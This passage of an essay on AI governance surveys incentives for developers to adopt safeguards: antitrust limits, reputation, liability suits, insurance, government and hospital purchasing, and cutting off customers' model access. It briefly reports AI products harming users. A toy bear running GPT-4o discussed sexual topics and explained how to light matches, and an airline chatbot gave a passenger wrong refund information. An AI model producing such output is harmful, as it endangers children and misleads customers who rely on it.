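Cryptographers have coordinated for decades with much less legal risk than AI companies would face if they agreed to limit or delay their models. US law treats open standards bodies fairly leniently, partly because a common standard usually helps products work together and gives buyers more choice. An agreement to use the key exchange X25519MLKEM768 doesn't reduce what anyone sells. AI companies could probably agree on a format for incident reports or a test for containment in the same way. An agreement to train less capable models, or to release them later, looks more like the restraints on output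 that antitrust law exists to prevent. Companies would face less legal risk if a government imposed the delay.

### What could supply the missing incentive

Reputation gives developers some reason to adopt safety practices. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies often then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. This pressure also works best for practices that recruits can see from outside the company.

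#### Liability

Lawsuits make a developer pay for more of the harm it causes. In the earlier example, the safeguard becomes worthwhile once the developer expects to pay for more than 20% of the damage.

There is some evidence that lawsuits change developers' behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT, a week after being sued by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. The following month Character.AI, which offers conversations with fictional characters and faced several suits from families, said it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats. Regulators and legislators were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

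Deployers can be liable too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A hospital worried about similar liability has good reason to ask its vendor how the note-taking model was tested.

Amodei argues that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability. He also argues that liability alone is not enough, and he is probably right, because courts act after someone is hurt and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. It is also difficult to sue whoever removed the safeguards from an open-weight model if nobody can identify them.

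#### Insurance

Insurers have changed security practice before. From about 2021, after heavy losses to ransomware, many refused to sell or renew cyber insurance unless the customer used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. The measure was cheap, easy to check and known to prevent common attacks.

Few AI safety measures meet all three conditions, and insurers have little data on losses. Some have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Others want to set requirements for coverage instead. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure AI agents, launched in 2025, offering a standard, audits and insurance together. If it collects reliable data on claims, it could learn which safeguards reduce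 losses. So far there is little public evidence that an insurer has caused a frontier developer to change a model.

#### Government purchasing

Federal purchasing created the market for validated cryptographic modules, and it could create one for tested AI products. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, including testing it before use and monitoring it afterward. After that, agencies must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. The rule binds agencies, so it will affect developers only if agencies turn products down.

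Government purchasing can also work against safeguards. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic gave up sales to keep the restrictions, but another supplier might drop them. A purchasing standard therefore needs fixed public requirements, as FIPS 140-3 has, so that an official can't trade safeguards away during a contract dispute.

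Hospitals also buy AI tools. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It asks hospitals to check AI tools locally and monitor them after installation. If the Commission required this for accreditation, thousands of hospitals would make the same demand of their vendors, including many with too few staff to negotiate it alone.

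#### Access to models and cloud services

The quickest recorded change came after a developer cut off a customer. In November 2025 a US consumer group tested Kumma, a teddy bear that used GPT-4o, and found that it would discuss sexual topics and explain how to light matches. OpenAI suspended the account of the bear's maker, FoloToy. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, reviewed its safeguards and put it back on sale later that month.

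Developers and cloud hosts could make such conditions routine, for example by requiring companies that sell to hospitals or children to show test results before getting access. But they earn money from the customers they would have to refuse, and in this case OpenAI acted only after outsiders had published their findings. A toymaker that loses its account today can switch to an open-weight model a few months behind the leading ones, and run it on its own machines or through a less strict host.
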